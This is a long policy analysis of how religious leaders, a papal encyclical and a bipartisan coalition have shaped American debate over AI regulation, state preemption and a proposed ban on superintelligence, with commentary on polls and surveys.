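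Schuldt's experiment avoids this problem, because a random half of the respondents saw a photograph of Francis and were asked how familiar they were with his views on climate change. The share calling it a moral issue was 5 points higher in that half. Among Republicans it was 9 points higher, at 39% against 30%, which is the opposite of a backlash. But both gaps are small for the sample. With about 606 people in each half, the margin on the difference between them is:

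1.96 × √( 0.51 × 0.49 / 606 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 606 ) = 0.056, or 5.6 points

For Republicans alone it would be around 10 points. Schuldt's team may have used a more sensitive test than a comparison of percentages, but the result is not strong. It also concerns a brief reminder almost a year after the letter, not the effect of the letter itself. Among Republicans, 36% said they felt personally responsible for causing climate change, whether or not they had seen the photograph.

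These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Annenberg's researchers looked for a change in the whole public within two weeks, while the panel researchers waited over three months and looked mainly at Catholics. Schuldt measured whether people saw a moral issue, which they can do without wanting a new law. A review co-written by Landrum (2022) seems about right in finding strong evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently, and weaker evidence of small increases in overall concern that may not have lasted. If so, a pope can slightly polarise an issue while slightly raising average concern.

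### What Leo asks for in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV said within days of his election in 2025 that he considered AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it ten days later. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII set out what employers and governments owed workers during the Industrial Revolution.

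His main request to lawmakers is for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who don't abdicate their responsibility. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, list several others:

- Nobody should entrust lethal, irreversible decisions to an AI system, and it should always be possible to tell who ordered a strike with AI weapons.
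- Companies should not systematically sacrifice jobs to increase their profits.
- Developers and political leaders should slow down and reflect on what they are doing.

Leo also objects to a few companies holding so much data and power. He doubts that a company can solve this by making its models more ethical, because a few people would still decide what counts as ethical.

Pope Leo XIV's word "disarmed" attracted the most attention. In his speech launching the encyclical, published in the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he compared AI to nuclear energy and said it must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". But he also told the audience not to fear AI, and said that disarming it wasn't enough because people also had to build. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks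 new ground with encyclical on AI* (2026), the encyclical presents the choice as one between two building projects from the Bible, the arrogant Tower of Babel and the shared rebuilding of Jerusalem, and says explicitly that it is not a choice for or against technology.

Leo didn't mention superintelligence in his speech, and neither Winfield and colleagues nor Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports any call to prohibit it. His appeals to slow down overlap with what supporters of a ban want. But a government could create an oversight body, forbid autonomous killing and protect workers' jobs, and still let companies build a machine that outperforms everyone. Counting Leo as a supporter of a ban based on this letter would therefore be misleading.

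### An AI company on the stage

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He said outsiders therefore had to tell the companies when they were failing, and he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He also described parts of advanced AI systems as "mysterious, even unsettling".

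Some critics saw the invitation as papal approval of Anthropic, which was in a legal battle with the Trump administration over the military's use of its technology. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, compared it to a papal audience with a head of state, which recognises power without endorsing how the guest uses it. The comparison is reasonable, though a head of state doesn't usually help present the pope's teaching. Boyd's defence is more believable because his employer wants to prohibit something that companies like Anthropic are trying to build, though he praised the company's "genuine goodwill".

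The invitation came out of the Minerva Dialogues, nearly ten years of private talks between church leaders and technology executives. These contacts give the church better information than most critics of the industry have. They also expose it to lobbying, and Vatican officials wouldn't say who had contributed to the encyclical.

### How the encyclical spread

Many people saw jokes about the 42,300-word papal teaching, though few read it. AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) describes a meme account with more than 3 million followers that posted about the call to disarm AI with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Isabel Thurston, a Catholic comedian from Boston, filmed herself and a friend drinking margaritas while they studied a printed copy, and the video had over 3 million views on Instagram.

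Video views are a poor measure of how many people learned what Pope Leo wants. Only 19% of Americans in Maibach's panel, and 24% of Catholics, knew of Pope Francis's climate letter four months after it appeared. Of the Catholics who attended services, 26% had heard at least a little there about the pope's views on global warming. Parishes evidently did not pass the message on very reliably, and a popular video may well reach more young Catholics than a sermon does.

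The "woke pope" caption was friendly, but it could do some harm if conservatives come to see AI regulation as a left-wing cause. Leo has publicly criticised Trump and the war in Iran. In the encyclical, he also calls the church's "just war" theory outdated. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, has used that theory to answer Leo's criticism. A conservative who dislikes the pope's views on Iran finds them in the same document as his views on AI.

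Leo is popular enough to take some criticism. A June poll put his favourable ratings 37 points above his unfavourable ones, while Trump's were 17 points below, according to America magazine's *Poll: Trump trails Pope Leo by 54 points in favorability rating* (2026). But cross-pressure depends on Catholics who like Trump, and a national average is weak evidence of their views. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*, 78% of 1,848 Catholics had a favourable view of him, down from 84% in summer 2025. The fall is probably real, since the margin of error for Catholics was 3.2 points. Interviews began the day after the encyclical's launch, but Leo's quarrel with Trump is at least as likely to have caused the fall.

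AI is less partisan than climate change was in 2015, which should help Pope Leo XIV. Catholic Culture argues that he wrote about AI before most people had formed firm opinions on it, whereas Leo XIII's letter came more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began. This advantage may not last, though, since Pew Research Center surveys show Democrats becoming more worried about AI and Republicans becoming less worried.

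### What lawmakers have done with it

Catholic lobbyists say the encyclical is being noticed in Washington. In the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Anthony Granado, who lobbies for the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, said everyone he talked to was excited about Leo. The article quotes no member of Congress. Granado has good reason to say his side is being heard, and politicians would want to be polite about a popular pope when talking to his bishops.

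In Minnesota, legislative staff asked the state Catholic conference's chaplain to lead a study group on the letter. This shows some interest, although attending a study group doesn't commit anyone to a vote.

Most of the bills that Granado and his colleagues want to pass predate the encyclical. The Kids Online Safety Act had 76 co-sponsors from both parties and had been stuck in the Senate since 2025. A bill to make employers report jobs lost to AI dates from November 2025. Minnesota lawmakers passed a social media law that the state's bishops supported, but rejected the bishops' proposal to ban recreational chatbots for minors. The state's regular session ends in mid-May, and Leo published the encyclical after that. None of these bills concerns superintelligence.

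By September, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed the encyclical (McLellan, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). In 2023 Gates had doubted that the pause letter would solve anything. Leo's encyclical is easier to endorse because he doesn't ask any particular company to stop a project. The congressman's support matters more to the church than a technology founder's, but a useful test of the encyclical's influence is whether he or anyone else now sponsors a bill they wouldn't have sponsored without it.

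### Has anyone measured its effect on opinion?

No published poll or experiment seems to have tested whether *Magnifica Humanitas* changed anyone's view of AI. Some polls that reporters have linked to the encyclical were finished before it appeared, so they can show only that people already agreed with parts of it.

Catholics accept AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human contact, according to a March 2026 survey by ACS Technologies (Ignitum Today, *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views*, 2026). The company sells software to churches, so it has a commercial interest in their use of technology. The Elon University Poll surveyed North Carolina in April and found far more opposition to hypothetical data centres than support for them. Respondents strongly supported limiting AI in schools, but a majority also wanted students to learn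 about AI's benefits and risks before they finish high school. The poll's director, Jason Husser, said that parts of the Pope's encyclical resonated with "many, but far from all" American adults (Beecher Local, *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed*, 2026).

National polls taken before and after the encyclical's launch show no jump in concern about AI. In Quinnipiac's surveys, for example, expectations of harm from AI hardly changed between March and September. But these polls would easily miss an effect on Catholics. If a fifth of Americans are Catholic and the encyclical made 5% of them more worried, the national figure would rise by only one point.

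The Pew Research Center may already have the data for a better test. It asked Americans in June 2025 and June 2026 whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, and it interviews members of the same panel repeatedly. Researchers could compare how Catholics' answers changed with how everyone else's did, as Schonfeld and Winter-Levy did for climate change, and separate Republican Catholics from Democratic ones. A lot happened in AI during that year, but most of the news reached Catholics and Protestants alike. To learn about opinion on superintelligence, researchers would need a new question, because the existing one measures concern about AI in daily life.

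### Paolo Benanti's two signatures

Paolo Benanti probably has the longest record in AI policy of any clergyman. He is a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He advised Pope Francis on AI and served on a United Nations AI advisory body. He also helped develop the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 document in which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others endorsed principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability.

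Nobody enforces the Rome Call, so companies could sign it without changing much, but it kept them talking to the Vatican. In October 2025 Benanti signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, so no company trying to build it could sign without abandoning its plan.

Headlines that called Benanti the pope's AI adviser lent the statement some papal authority. But an adviser's signature doesn't commit the pope, and seven months later Leo published an encyclical whose best-known demands stop well short of a prohibition. It's unclear how much of that text reflects Benanti's advice.

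### Evangelical leaders

Evangelical leaders may have more influence than the pope over Republican politicians, because white evangelicals are among the party's most loyal voters. Johnnie Moore, the early Trump supporter who signed the superintelligence statement, had already written to the president about AI in May 2025 with Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. They told Trump that people of faith wanted powerful tools to cure diseases, and that nobody should build autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and beyond anyone's control. They suggested something like an advisory council, a far smaller request than the prohibition Moore supported five months later.

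The letter was well suited to Trump. Moore and Rodriguez praised his leadership and left him free to favour American technology while opposing one kind of machine. That should reduce cross-pressure, since an evangelical Republican can agree with them without feeling disloyal to the president. There is no sign that the letter changed federal policy, and Trump's staff were still trying to reduce limits on AI when the superintelligence statement came out that October.

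Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed the statement, for somewhat different reasons. Moore called superintelligence immoral and unnecessary, while Kim warned that a race to build it without clear moral limits could spoil AI's potential to relieve suffering. Moore's objection would apply even without a race, but Kim's leaves more room for careful development later. The statement accommodates both positions because it calls for a prohibition that could end.

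In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm published a statement of principles on AI, signed by dozens of evangelicals. The signatories expected AI to surpass many human abilities one day, but wrote that nothing people create could replace humans as bearers of God's image or defeat God's plan for the world. A believer who takes this literally has less reason than others to fear human extinction from AI, but just as much reason to object to weapons, deception or lost jobs. In June 2023 delegates to the convention's annual meeting passed a resolution that urged leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care, but did not ask for a ban. Such resolutions don't bind individual churches, and many members never hear of them.

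No study seems to have tested whether evangelical leaders change their followers' views on AI. A September 2015 poll by the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College suggests that evangelicals will at least consider a cause supported by a religious leader outside their tradition. Among evangelicals, 46% supported Pope Francis's call for climate action and 33% opposed it, the National Catholic Reporter reported. But the pollsters asked whether people agreed with the pope, and some of those who did had presumably agreed before he spoke. Religious conservatives have also joined the fight over whether Congress should override state AI laws, where they may influence lawmakers more than the public.

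### Other churches and faiths

Some Protestant and ecumenical leaders welcomed *Magnifica Humanitas*. Peter Prove, who directs international affairs for the World Council of Churches, came closest to the concerns of the superintelligence campaign. According to Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups*, he wrote on LinkedIn that developers should have built artificial general intelligence in the equivalent of a laboratory for the most dangerous germs. His post was not a decision by the council's member churches. He praised Leo's wisdom and empathy but also insulted the people who run the industry, which will do little to help the dialogue Leo wants with them.

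Dietrich Werner, president of the ethics organisation Globethics, thinks Leo's invitation to join the conversation extends to Jews, Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and secular humanists. Jewish and Muslim leaders had already signed the Rome Call, an earlier Vatican effort, in January 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. They agreed to general principles, so their signatures are weak evidence of how their traditions would view a prohibition on superintelligence.

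### Should churches advise on regulation?

Religious leaders have no special knowledge of how AI works, as Leo concedes. At the launch he said that the church doesn't have "technical answers" and doesn't want to displace experts, but that it has a tradition of thinking about what human beings are and need. That tradition helps with questions such as whether a machine should decide to kill someone. It helps less with superintelligence, where much of the argument is about whether engineers could control such a system, which moral teaching can't settle. In comments published by the Catholic University of America, a scholar notes that some of Leo's claims about AI can be tested with evidence, while his deepest concerns, about public truth and concentrated power, go beyond what surveys can measure.

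Catholic Church leaders failed for decades to protect children from abusive priests, so people might ask why they should advise anyone else on oversight. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, accepts that the question is fair but answers that the church learned how secrecy and deference stop an institution from correcting itself. The church faced a reckoning only after a *Boston Globe* investigation in 2002, and Leo thanks journalists in the encyclical for helping it reform. Hurley argues that AI companies have the same problem and can't fully regulate themselves, however sincere their staff are.

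This is a strong argument for outside oversight because it rests on a failure that the church admits and suffered for. It doesn't show that bishops know which form of oversight would work, and Hurley thinks the church still has to share more power with its own members. He also approves of Leo's decision not to propose specific regulations, because he thinks institutions should learn before they prescribe. Legislators may approve less, since they have to specify which models a law covers and what happens to a company that breaks it, and the encyclical gives them little help with either.

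Conservatives made a different complaint in 2015, that the pope was meddling in politics. Leo's reply is that the church is part of society and has to concern itself with the forces that shape it. American clergy have campaigned on subjects from slavery to abortion, so it would be odd to exclude them from AI. People who don't share their faith can judge their arguments about work and war on the merits. The complaint is stronger when a religious leader presents a disputed policy as a religious duty. The distinction between doctrine and prudential judgment lets Catholics accept Leo's teaching on human dignity and still argue that a particular AI bill is a bad way to protect it. It also lets conservative Catholics resolve cross-pressure without thinking less of the pope.

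## How left and right came to work together on AI

Evangelical leaders such as Johnnie Moore have allied on AI with trade unions and progressive campaigners, whom they oppose on most other subjects. The alliance also includes child-safety groups, researchers who fear human extinction, and people who don't want a data centre near their homes. Its members got the result they wanted in July 2025, when the Senate refused to override state AI laws, but they still disagree about what a federal law should contain. Voters of both parties want fairly similar safety rules, although Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans.

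### What each group fears and wants

| Group | Main fears | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and progressives, such as Senator Bernie Sanders | Lost jobs, and wealth going to a few owners | Protection for workers and a share in AI's profits; Sanders also wants a halt to new data centres |
| Populist conservatives, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley | Technology companies' power over workers and families | Federal testing of advanced models, and no AI companions for children |
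| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that form attachments with children or encourage self-harm | Testing before release, and legal liability |
| Religious conservatives | Machines that displace family, faith and human dignity | No legal personhood for AI |
| AI-risk organisations | Loss of control and extinction | A prohibition on superintelligence, or strict conditions on building it |
| Opponents of data centres | Electricity bills, water use and noise | Local bans or conditions on construction |

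These groups can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, a duty to test chatbots before release appeals to a parent who worries about self-harm, a conservative who distrusts Silicon Valley, and a researcher who wants regulators to get some practice before more dangerous models arrive.

When a demand helps only some members of a coalition, the others can support it in exchange for something else. For example, a union loses nothing by opposing legal personhood for machines, and a church group loses little by calling for AI's profits to be shared.

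Sharing an opponent helps left and right work together. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". He wants AI to work for the family, the American worker and the common good (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). A union leader could agree with nearly all of that. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, has written AI bills with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, including one that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme.

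### The other side is divided too

Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he worries that China would gain an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reports. Technology investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds AI companies, argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the Future of Life Institute's work "doomerism" that would hold back innovation, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

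Technology companies mostly make a narrower argument about cost. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So over 90% of the estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which the group assumed. Its count of state bills is more solid. Legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them.

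People who put competition with China first agree with the administration about regulation but often disagree with it about chip exports. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train AI, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader now support adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. One of the proposals would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

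Restricting China's access to chips could help the campaign against superintelligence by weakening the most common objection to an American slowdown, which is that China would overtake the US. An AI-risk researcher and a China hawk can therefore support the same export controls, even though the researcher wants both countries to slow down and the hawk wants the US to win.

### What 99 to 1 shows

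The alliance's main test has been preemption, in which a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Almost every group in the alliance had something to lose. Child-safety campaigners had been winning state laws on social media and chatbots, and Tennessee had recently passed a law protecting singers' voices. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

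The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican behind the NO FAKES Act, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, who led the Senate push for the moratorium. She then abandoned the compromise and moved to delete the whole provision.

Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was going to lose, so senators who liked the idea had no reason to vote to keep it. Even Cruz voted to delete it. The vote is good evidence that the moratorium's supporters couldn't assemble a majority, but not that 99 senators would reject a different kind of preemption.

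The 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws was an easy one for a left-right alliance to win. Blackburn, a teachers' union and an AI-risk researcher could all oppose it without agreeing on which state laws were worth keeping. A prohibition on superintelligence needs a majority for one particular text, and the 2025 vote is weak evidence of whether the same people could form that majority.

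### Attempts after the vote

| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In effect, but cannot repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a national standard | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | House draft with three-year preemption | 203 state lawmakers objected |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement on state AI laws | Still a proposal |
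| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

The executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off part of a federal broadband fund for any state whose AI rules count as "onerous". Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president lacks the authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an order can't do this by itself, but lawsuits and lost funding can still make a state reconsider its AI laws.

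Colorado may have softened its 2024 AI Act partly because of lawsuits. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's politicians had been trying to soften the act before the lawsuits, so it's hard to say how much the pressure mattered. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

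In Utah the White House opposed an AI bill from a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, a former Google sales manager. The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee approved the bill unanimously, but it never became law. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, so defying the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin his standing with the party's voters there.

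The June House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against what seems to be the same draft, warning that the technology industry would use its preemption clause in court to strike down state measures. Fiefia, who signed the letter, also objects to the length of the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

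### Where the fight stood in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce their general laws.

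On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill's ceiling on state rules into a floor. If the federal law gave companies 30 days to report a safety incident, a ceiling would stop states from setting a shorter deadline. A floor would let Utah require reports within 15 days, but the federal deadline would override a state law that allowed 60. The floor suits the alliance, but it keeps many of the differences between state laws that companies wanted Congress to remove. Courts would also have to decide which of two laws is "more protective", and this is much harder with, say, two kinds of audit than with deadlines.

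Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, but it wouldn't prohibit the practice. Many researchers see this as the most likely route to superintelligence.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, so a new moratorium without federal rules looks unlikely. They will still need Republican votes to pass most bills, because their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes required, and Trump can veto what gets through. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write AI bills. Two Democrats and a Republican lead it.

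### Only 16% would bar states from acting

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about preemption directly.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate AI until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States may set their own AI rules | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| States may not regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |

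The rest weren't sure. The institute adds the first two rows and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That is a fair way to judge opinion on the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state AI regulation without putting anything in its place.

The same figures are a less clear guide to opinion on a bill such as the FRONTIER Act. Half of the voters chose an answer in which states act only *until* Congress does. Many of them would presumably let a federal law replace state laws, which is what the technology industry says it wants. Adding the first and third rows gives 66% who might accept federal rules alone. The survey didn't offer the floor that Trahan now proposes, or specify how strict the federal law would be. Voters who would welcome a strict federal law in place of state laws might reject a weak one.

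### The Pro-Human declaration

By early 2026 the alliance had won a vote but had no common programme, so the Future of Life Institute set out to write one. In January about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and participants didn't know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises reporting by The Verge. The organisers had invited technology executives to a 2017 conference but kept the industry out of this one. Hardin says that participants wrote the text over several workshops and that the coalition ratified it in New Orleans.

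*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released on 4 March, contains 33 principles under five headings. The last column of the table is an interpretation based on what the groups ask for elsewhere.

| Heading | Principles | Examples | Groups it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off switch; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown | AI-risk organisations |
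| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies or bailouts; widely shared prosperity | Unions, progressives, populists |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Testing of chatbots for suicide risk; labels on AI content | Child-safety and religious groups |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood; free speech; control over personal data | Religious conservatives, privacy groups |
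| Company responsibility | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives | Parents, consumer groups |

The third principle repeats the demand of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* almost word for word. A group can now endorse a prohibition as one of 33 items, which is much easier than making it the group's main cause. This helped bring in organisations with other priorities, but their support for the prohibition itself may be shallow. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, probably signed because of concerns about AI in classrooms.

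Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Moore, Walter Kim and Yoshua Bengio had also signed the 2025 statement. The more important additions are organisations with members and staff, such as the teachers' union, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Public Citizen. New individual endorsers include the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. None of the endorsers named in the institute's announcement was a serving member of Congress.

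The full list is less impressive than its length suggests. It includes a travel website and a sports photography business, and several organisations appear twice. At least 15 of the individual endorsers work for the Future of Life Institute. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies "will need elaboration" before they could become policy.

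### How the declaration's poll asked its questions

The Future of Life Institute also polled 1,004 likely voters through online panels on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 89% preferred the first approach, compared with 73% of Trump voters.

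*AI Principles* (2026) gives the exact wording of the two statements. The first combined human control, honest claims about AI, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, privacy, and accountability for harm, so a respondent who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose it. The second defended speed and markets but didn't mention curing diseases or competing with China, which are probably the two most persuasive arguments for speed. The 80% result therefore can't show that voters support the declaration as a whole.

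Respondents then rated the principles one at a time. On a prohibition of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, they answered:

- strongly agree, 45%
- somewhat agree, 24%
- not sure, 24%
- disagree, somewhat or strongly, 9%

(The figures add up to more than 100 because of rounding.) Although 69% agreed with the prohibition and only 9% disagreed, it was the least popular of the seven principles on human control. The other six got between 76% and 85%. Respondents had also just read several paragraphs in favour of keeping AI under control, and no argument against a prohibition. The 64% in the institute's 2025 poll came from a different question, so the higher figure here doesn't show that support has grown.

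Some answers look careless. Eight percent strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children, and probably few of them meant it. Strong disagreement was at most 4% on the first seven principles but between 6% and 10% on nearly all in the second half of the list, which suggests that people got tired or lost track of the negatives. The institute's announcement mistakenly calls "Humanity must remain in control" the most popular principle, at 83%, although 85% agreed that people should have the authority to understand and override AI systems.

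### Where agreement ends

None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions China, the environment, data centres, or how to divide power between the states and the federal government. Leaving these topics out probably made the declaration possible, because the alliance's members disagree about all four.

The alliance is divided over whether to ban the most dangerous AI development or set standards for it. Groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI want to stop it. But a union that asks for a share of AI's profits expects the technology to keep making them, and Moore wants powerful tools to cure diseases quickly. Voters are also split. When the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and regulatory guardrails, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban. If Congress seriously considered mandatory safety standards, much of the alliance might accept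 them and stop campaigning.

**State or federal power.** Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. These positions are fairly close, but a prohibition on superintelligence would need a federal agency that could inspect companies and stop their work. Conservatives who opposed preemption because they distrust Washington may not want to create one.

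The declaration opposes AI that curtails free speech. Left and right can both support that in general terms, but agreeing on particular laws is harder. Colorado's original act tried to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Progressives saw it as civil rights law, while Trump objected in an executive order that it could force AI models to give false answers. A conservative can defend a state's right to regulate AI and still think this law was a bad one.

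Sanders and many local campaigners oppose data centres outright, partly because of the electricity and water they use. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call minimising AI's environmental harm highly important. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth, which data centres may bring to a poor rural county.

Republicans were also more eager to compete with China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of them supported export controls on AI, compared with 61% of Democrats. Slightly fewer Republicans than Democrats supported shared international safety standards (49% to 55%), but a worldwide prohibition would require much more of the US than those standards would.

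### Are voters dividing by party?

It depends on the question. The figures below are from the AI Policy Institute's June survey, except the last row, which is from AP-NORC in September.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build smarter-than-human AI only once companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Guaranteed "off switch" | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Government tests for national security risks | 56% | 65% | 9 |
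| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Safety review similar to that for new drugs | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half | Roughly 25 |

The widest partisan gap in the AI Policy Institute's study is 17 points, on a temporary ban. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and mistakenly names export controls as the widest gap, though at least four others are wider. With about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error on the 17-point gap is about 7 points by the simple formula and perhaps 10 after weighting, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Gaps of 5 points or less may not be real.

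The two rows on government testing come from the same people on the same day, but Republicans were keener on the security version and Democrats on the one that compared AI models with new medicines. The security question began by saying that the federal government was already working with AI companies on tests, so some Democrats may have pictured Trump's officials doing the testing. Democrats are also used to defending the kind of regulation that applies to new medicines.

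Something similar probably explains most of the contrast between the first row and the last. The proposal that companies should first show they can control AI doesn't mention government or any drawbacks, and it concerns machines that don't exist yet. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised agreement in both parties. "Too fast" is a judgement on current development, under a Republican president who has publicly argued against slowing down. Loyal Republicans who say AI is moving too fast are mildly criticising him, and the poll gave them the more comfortable option of answering "about right".

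The polls differ in other ways too. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters from volunteer panels in June, while AP-NORC surveyed a random sample of adults in late September, after Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown. One pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to find out how much of the contrast comes from the wording.

Pew's surveys show opposite trends among Democrats and Republicans, which is some evidence that their moods about AI are diverging. There is less evidence that their policy views are diverging too, partly because few pollsters have repeated a policy question and reported the results by party. Neither party has fully made AI its own issue, either. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten of each trusted neither party. People who don't associate a policy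 with a party have less reason to reject it out of loyalty, but those associations could form quickly if AI becomes a regular subject of campaign speeches.

### Do bipartisan endorsements help?

An experiment on energy policy partly supports the case for putting Bannon and Rice on the same list. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook asked Americans about an energy law and varied which party's politicians appeared as its supporters. People tended to judge the law by their own party's position. This tendency weakened when some politicians from each party backed the law, but not when both parties backed it by broad consensus. This may be because people can still follow their own party when there is a consensus, whereas a split within the parties makes them look at the law itself.

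Alexandra Flores and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in seven countries for *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022). Liberals and conservatives both liked a pandemic policy more when it came from politicians on their own side than when the same policy came from their opponents. Policies from bipartisan coalitions and nonpartisan experts had wider support.

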